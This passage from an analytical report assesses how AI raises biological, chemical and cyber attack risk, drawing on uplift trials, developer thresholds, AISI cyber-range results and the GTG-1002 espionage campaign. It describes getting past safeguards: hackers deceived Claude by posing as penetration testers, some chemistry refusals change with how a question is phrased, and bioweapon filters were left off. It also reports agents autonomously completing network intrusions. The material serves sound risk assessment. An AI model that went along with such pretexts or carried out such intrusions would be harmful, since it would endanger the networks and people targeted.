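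The table's range for the whole attack is somewhat too wide, because it is calculated as if the trial's errors were the same size and in the same direction for all five steps. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 0.3% to 5%, which is still more than a factor of ten. The errors are probably related to some degree, since a model that is better than expected at one technical task is often better than expected at others.

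The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more. If a single skill determines success at every step, anyone who can do the first step can do them all. The attack then succeeds 30% of the time without AI, and a 1.4 multiplier raises this only to 42%. A mixed population of attackers falls in between. If one attacker in ten has a 90% chance at each step and the rest have about a 23% chance, the average is still 30% per step, but about 6% of attacks succeed. Treating steps as independent when the same people tend to succeed at all of them therefore underestimates how often attacks succeed and overestimates AI's proportional effect. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, for example when rushing one step alerts the defenders before the next.

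AI may also do nothing for one of the five steps. If it multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 on only the other four, the attack's overall chance of success is 0.9% instead of 1.3%. Even if AI made those four steps certain to succeed, the overall chance could not exceed 30%, the chance of the step it didn't help with. If that step had only a 1% chance, the attack would succeed at most 1% of the time.

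The best argument that hands-on skill, materials and intent are the real limits is that information is only an early step in an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain in which someone still has to make a biological agent, test it and release it, so a model that only supplies information might leave the hardest steps unchanged. But the experts Righetti interviewed mostly doubted that any single step blocks all attempts. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so the effects of weakening several barriers multiply. In a five-step example, making one step certain multiplies the chance of success by about 3, and making two certain multiplies it by 11.

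The three limits work differently. Hands-on skill can partly be taught, and trials can measure whether a model can teach it. A model can't supply physical materials, so controls on them remain useful even if AI gets much better. If hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, attacks are likely to be few and expected harm is low, with or without AI. But AI can still raise expected harm by the same proportion as it would if many people wanted to start one, so scarce intent is only a weak reason to think AI makes no difference.

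Righetti estimated how AI could change the risk from "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people. He imagined an AI system that enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped them plan an attack. The number of people able to produce such a virus would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of a resulting epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year, largely because the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are less likely to attempt an attack. He also assumed that AI would double the share of non-specialists who attempt one.

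Nobody has shown that any model meets the conditions in his scenario. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five proven forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had read his estimates first, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. The result is less useful as a forecast than as a guide to what would have to be true for the risk to be large.

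### More attackers or worse attacks

AI can make existing attacks available to more people, which mainly raises the number of attackers and their chance of success. It can also help attackers who are already the most capable carry out worse attacks. This mainly raises the damage each successful attack does, though it can also bring previously secure targets within reach.

A thousand extra attacks that each cause $1 million in damage add as much expected harm as one extra attack that causes $1 billion. But a country can insure against the smaller attacks, and its police can learn from the early ones. The single large attack may come without warning, and there may be no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

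The spread of skills is also easier to study. Researchers can give novices a known task and count how many complete it with and without a model. They can't easily run this kind of trial for something nobody has done, so they have to rely on experts to judge whether a new design would work. Righetti focused on the spread of known skills, and suggests that his main estimate is therefore a lower bound on the total biological risk. When he added AI help with identifying more dangerous viruses, expected deaths from lone attackers rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

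More severe attacks can become widely available over time. A method that only a leading state's laboratory could devise this year may take far less skill to copy once someone publishes it or an open-weight model can reproduce it.

### Attackers compared

The table gives a rough judgment for each type of attacker. "Safeguards" refers to those on commercial models, and "deterrence" means discouraging an attack by threatening punishment.

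| Attacker | Main shortage | What AI can supply | Do safeguards bind it? | Can it be deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Skill, persistence | Teaching, troubleshooting | Mostly | Some can |
| Terrorist groups | Specialists they can trust | Expertise without recruiting | Partly | Poorly |
| Criminal groups | Skilled labor | Automation, more targets | Partly | Partly, through lost profit |
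| Less capable states | Experienced teams | Faster training and research | Weakly | Usually |
| Leading states | Staff time | Speed, scale, new methods | Hardly | From destruction, but rarely from spying |

Individuals have the most to gain in proportion, because they start with the least. In Righetti's scenario, the share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from about 1% to 11%, while the share of biology PhDs with laboratory experience only doubles, from 20% to 40%. Safeguards are most useful against individuals, because an impatient novice is more likely than anyone else to give up after a few refusals and less likely to be able to retrain an open-weight model. A lone attacker may no longer need an accomplice, which is worrying because accomplices sometimes go to the police. A commercial model's developer can see the conversation, which partly makes up for this, but nobody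 can see it if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home. The fear of prison deters some individuals but does little to deter those who expect to die in the attack.

Terrorist groups can be well funded and still fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to figures Righetti collected. Estimates for the state biological weapons programs of South Africa ($30 million) and Iraq ($80 million) are in the same range. The cult failed several times to produce biological weapons and settled for sarin, a nerve agent. So it probably lacked people who could make the work succeed. Expert advice on demand might have helped, though we can't know whether it would have been enough.

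Terrorist groups also have cheaper options. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks, and most groups have stuck to guns and explosives because they work. AI makes terrorist use of biological or chemical weapons more likely only if it makes those weapons attractive compared with a bomb.

Of the five types, a well-funded terrorist group may be the hardest to restrain. It can afford the hardware and staff to run an open-weight model without safeguards, and it may have no territory or government to threaten with retaliation. The remaining options are to prevent an attack through intelligence work and control of materials, and to build defenses good enough to make an attack look like a waste of effort.

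Criminal groups mostly lack skilled workers, and they can profit from attacks that usually fail. At the 0.24% success rate in the five-step example, a gang that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 22% chance of at least one success, which rises to 73% if the success rate is 1.3%. Computer attacks are cheap enough to repeat like this, whereas a failed attempt to make a weapon may use up months of work and attract the police. Gangs can also get around safeguards by opening new accounts or moving to open-weight models, though both take time and money.

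Criminals want profit, which gives them a reason to avoid provoking governments. After a ransomware attack in 2021 shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, the gang responsible said it aimed to make money, not to cause problems for society. Within days, it announced that it was closing. This kind of restraint depends on the gang knowing whom it is attacking, and it might know less about its victims if its AI agents choose them.

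Unlike terrorist groups, less capable states can build laboratories openly, buy equipment under cover of civilian research, and wait years for results. They are more likely to lack experienced teams than facilities or time, and AI could help them train new staff and avoid known dead ends. Safeguards on commercial AI models constrain them only weakly, since a government can use front companies or run open-weight models on its own computers. But a state has leaders, territory and trade to protect, so the threat of sanctions or retaliation helps deter it. That threat depends on the victim being able to prove who was responsible, and AI might make this harder by letting a weak state copy another state's methods.

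Leading states already have most of what they need for an attack, except time. AI lets their existing specialists work on more targets at once and search for methods that no person has tried. Murray and colleagues' estimates from 2025 suggested that AI might slightly hinder espionage by such states, but this looks doubtful. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used AI agents for most of the work in an espionage campaign, and British intelligence expects the most capable states to be best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations. The refusals and classifiers on commercial models are little obstacle to a government that can train its own. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* therefore argues that the United States must use frontier AI to find out what its most dangerous enemies could do with it, which goes well beyond checking whether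 American companies' products are safe.

The threat of retaliation still gives a leading state strong reasons not to black out a rival's cities or release a disease. It deters spying much less, because governments spy on their rivals and expect to be spied on.

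## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

There has been no AI-enabled biological attack so far, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out in February 2026, so nobody can measure AI's contribution from real cases. The evidence comes mostly from experiments with volunteers and from developers' tests of their own models. There is better evidence about biological weapons than chemical ones, and far better evidence about AI's effect on what beginners can do than on what trained scientists can do.

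### Planning on paper

The early studies tested only the planning of attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, which RAND published in January 2024, was a red-team study in which 36 participants played the attackers. They worked in small teams, some with only the internet and others with the internet and one of two language models, and experts scored their plans. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models refused some of the teams' requests, so the study may have understated how much help a determined attacker could get from them.

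OpenAI avoided this problem in a trial it published the same month by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale among 50 biology experts and by 0.25 points among 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones do much better on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks that could be done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but did worse than the models alone. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for one of these sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions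 they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

AI agents can do some of the practical work too. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and one model wrote and ran working instructions for a laboratory robot. If robots like this become common, an attacker's lack of hands-on skill will matter less.

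### The laboratory trial

A model's high score on a written test doesn't show that a beginner can use its advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can, in the largest public trial of its kind. The 1.4 multiplier in the five-step example comes from this trial.

The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked independently in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use routinely.

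Participants received no training in the techniques. For each task, they had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

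The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%).

The difference of one person is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The team chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

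Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked within the tasks. The clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

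These models most likely helped beginners a little. A very large benefit looks unlikely, at least on a single task, but modest gains on several tasks can compound.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible answers that were wrong.

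Lack of hands-on experience is a real barrier, but five beginners in the internet-only group completed all the core tasks without AI or a teacher. More than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make an attack harder. But a real attacker might have advantages that the participants lacked, such as more than eight weeks to work and more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

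Funding is a smaller concern. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, whose members would presumably welcome a finding of low uplift. The funders were consulted on parts of the design, but they had little room to influence the result because the main measure was registered in advance and the assessors did not know the group assignments.

The only other public laboratory studies are much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about ten Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no experience of laboratory work attempted a simpler task. The study was useful as a pilot for larger trials but too small to support conclusions about uplift.

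This research provides little evidence about experts. A trained biologist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so might get more from the same model than a novice. Anthropic tested this with 33 PhD-level biologists in a written exercise, without laboratory work, and reported the results in its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but even the best plans made with AI had flaws. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, or one with any model from 2026.

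### Reassuring or out of date?

People who find the trial reassuring can point out that the forecasts were far off. Subject experts and proven forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do, which they had disagreed about.

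Critics reply that the trial tested outdated models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants could use only one of them, GPT-5, for about the last two weeks. The best model of November 2026 scores well above GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but the trial gives reason not to assume that general ability carries over to laboratory work.

Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, made a more specific criticism. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined one core task using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which needed only a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12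 completed the task, so by that count most failures seemed to be due to a lack of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination in their final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%, if we assume everyone started with a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues blame bad advice from the models for part of the failure, and say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

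If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have noticeably changed the trial's results.

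Other critics think analysts overestimate tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing, as a barrier to misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite, for example, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive without help from AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

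The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry, but one success is weak evidence of how many others tried and failed. The internet-only group is better evidence for this view, since some beginners taught themselves. But full success was rare in that group, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave most beginners little help, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Uplift is probably higher now because newer models make fewer of the errors that held people back. Any estimate of how much higher is a guess, and informed people have already overestimated uplift once.

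Repeating the trial would help more than further argument. The first one cost $1.9 million, much less than developers spend on a model. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months, and gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would matter for policy. Even a large gain wouldn't translate directly into attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a future trial to go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

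### What the developers concluded

Developers can't wait for a trial before every release, so they set thresholds in advance and judge whether a new model crosses them. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the rating as a precaution.

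Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025. The Hindustan Times explains that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than that the models had been shown to help, which is how developers could raise their ratings in the same year that a trial found no significant uplift.

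Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarizes the first, "CB-1", as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, "CB-2", concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in September. It also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

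In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, but said that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the most worrying of the public statements, because such actors already have some of the skills and equipment that novices lack.

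The threshold had changed shortly before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding. A model that greatly sped up a capable team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

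The companies made all these judgments themselves, and no outside body appears to have publicly reproduced the ratings of ChatGPT agent, Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5. Outsiders have, however, tested some of the abilities behind those ratings. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding supports the concern about known weapons, although making one takes more than a protocol.

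In an outside review, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, does not reach CB-2, using only evidence that the company had published. The review notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations that are hard for others to repeat. Readers can check whether such a finding follows from the published evidence, but not whether that evidence is complete.

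A rating also protects people only if its safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in its contractors' exchanges with the models. The company disclosed this itself in August 2026 and downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than it would have been with 133 million public chats, but an outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

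### Scientists who hid their purpose

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts, although it said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

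Anthropic had some basis for its suspicion. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists got around regional restrictions on the service and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that could have made a virus more dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Such experiments can also help with vaccines, and armed forces do legitimate medical research, so even this case is ambiguous.

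The five cases are only possible examples of augmented risk, because Anthropic did not establish that the users intended harm or that its models made them more able to cause it. It said the cases showed what its models could do, but did not show that anyone would use those abilities to develop a weapon. None of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the company considers older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 too weak to have given a skilled user much help with dangerous research.

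The cases are still useful evidence about who might seek help. All the users had scientific training, and at least one may have been working for a government, whereas the public laboratory trials have tested only beginners. Anthropic found these people only because they used its service, so its report can't include anyone who ran an open-weight model instead.

### Chemistry

Researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person as an infection can, so the harm depends more on how much an attacker can make and release. This limits the worst case but doesn't make an attack less likely. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin after its biological program had failed.

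The main public test of what AI adds is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released on October 28, 2026. Scale developed it under a 2025 research agreement with CAISI, the testing body now called CAISSI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

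Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts' assessments. The models answered most questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though it had expected one.

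The published results include no baseline for novices without a model, so the accuracy figures don't measure uplift, although Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study it. The figures are also Scale's own, and outsiders can't check them without access to the questions.

A separate benchmark supports the finding about refusals. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company building a facility to make chemicals, found that many models either refuse a lot of harmless chemistry or answer questions about controlled substances too freely. The same model could respond differently depending on how the question represented the molecule. Many models' refusals in chemistry seem to depend more on the form of a request than on its danger. If so, a patient attacker could try different forms to find one that the model will answer.

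### What the public can't see

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allow defensive research but ban the development and production of these weapons. Nobody can therefore lawfully test whether a group with an AI model could build a biological weapon by having the group build one. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did, and then argue about how closely the substitutes resemble the real thing.

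The treaties also provide less information about states' biological programs than about their chemical ones, because only the chemical convention has an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Without an equivalent for biological weapons, the public would probably learn that a government was using AI in a secret biological program only from a defector or an intelligence leak.

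Some of the remaining evidence is classified. Obama's 2009 order lets US officials classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which could cover a test of whether a model improves a real weapon design. Companies also withhold details. Anthropic did not name the scientists, institutions, countries or biological agents in its September cases, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what it redacts.

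This secrecy is reasonable, because a precise account of how a model helped one person could help the next. But it may make the public evidence look more reassuring than it should. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to authorize publication of the Active Site trial. Such a board would find it much harder to approve a study in which a model had greatly helped beginners.

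## Evidence on cyber attacks

Researchers can legally rehearse a cyber attack from start to finish, which they can't do with a biological weapon. They build a simulated network, direct a model to attack it and record how far the model gets. Real intrusions also leave records, although the victims and AI companies that hold them choose what to publish. The evidence is therefore better than for biological weapons, but most of it concerns what a model can do alone, and hardly any measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker.

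### The stages of an intrusion

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI as an attacker, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets into one machine, and sets up a way to stay there. The attacker then steals passwords or other credentials, gains an administrator's powers, and moves to other machines. The last stage is carrying out the attack's goal, which usually requires control of much of the network. In a hospital, an intrusion might start with a receptionist's email account and end at the server that stores every patient's file.

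AI first shortened the early stages of cyber attacks. In an assessment of the threat up to 2025, the NCSC judged that AI made attackers more capable at reconnaissance and at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. In minutes, a model can read everything a company has published about its staff, and it can then write each of them a different, plausible message.

Agents can also shorten the later stages of an attack. Intruders spend much of their time working out how an unfamiliar network is connected, trying something, and finding out why it failed. An agent can do this around the clock and on several networks at once. It can't shorten every delay, since someone still has to open the message, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to move slowly.

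AI can increase the risk from cyber attacks without creating new kinds of attack. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote-access service. The review, in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but will not change their goals.

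### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed 73% of expert-level challenges in April 2026. A year earlier, no model had completed any at that level. But each challenge tests only one skill, and a real intrusion requires many in sequence.

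UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

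In May, UK AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and waterworks.

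It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones. Ten attempts are too few to show that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which underlying success rates are compatible with a small number of trials. If a share p of n attempts succeeds, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it comes to (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Any success rate between 31% and 60% is compatible with both results, so the two versions may be equally good.

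The two versions may still differ in ability even though their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test compares them more directly. Given 9 successes in 20 attempts overall, chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so the data are weak evidence of an improvement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

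Models now succeed some of the time, which matters more than their exact success rate because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, the attempts might not be independent, since defenders who notice a failed attempt could change the passwords.

UK AISI says that its range The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that, for the May results, the attacker already had access to the network, so the ranges did not test whether a model could break in.

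If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone (an invented figure), an attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. To stop the attacker, somebody would still have to read the alert and act on it before the attack finished, and many small organizations have nobody to do this at night. The result is therefore decent evidence about weakly defended networks, but little evidence about a bank with a security team on duty.

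### How fast the skills are growing

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was every 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

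Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether their results reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

The February estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The measurements at the top of the scale are much less reliable, because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and UK AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

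UK AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The cap keeps results comparable across years but understates what newer models can do, because they gain more from a larger budget. An attacker would have no reason to observe it. But the tests are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which are only part of a real attack. The trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly at a narrow set of skills, but it can't be converted into a growth rate for successful attacks.

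### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from a cyber range that addresses some of the criticisms of The Last Ones. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers did not plant an attack route for models to find, and they added stronger controls, including automated protection on its machines. The NCSC reviewed the security design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

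GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it finished (an unrelated fault cut one short). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The table gives the Wilson interval for each result.

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded | 95% interval |
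|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

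Luck can't explain the December results, and the attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a skilled human tester charges $100 an hour, $168 pays for less than two hours of work. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began when staff went home at 6 p.m. could have finished before midnight.

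The caveats are serious, and UK AISI gives most of them itself. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that should have been reachable only through further attacks, although they still had no passwords. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated network had no real users or cloud services. The range had automated protection but still no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. UK AISI plans to fix the setup mistake and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

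Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His reading seems fair. The setup error weakens the claim that the models can defeat a hardened network from outside, but it matters less for the many companies whose networks are not hardened.

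In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that what people find difficult is only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult.

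### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known real case came before all of these tests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against about 30 organizations around the world. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic said the hackers got into only a small number of them.

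The group got past Claude's safeguards by falsely telling the model that it was helping a security company test its clients' defenses. Real security companies ask for this kind of help, so a model that refused every such request could not help defenders with these tests.

Anthropic reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. If that work would have taken the same share of staff time, a team that hands over 80% of it can run five times as many operations as before, and one that hands over 90% can run ten times as many. This raises the number of attempts per actor in the formula for expected harm, though the chance that each attempt succeeds could stay the same or fall.

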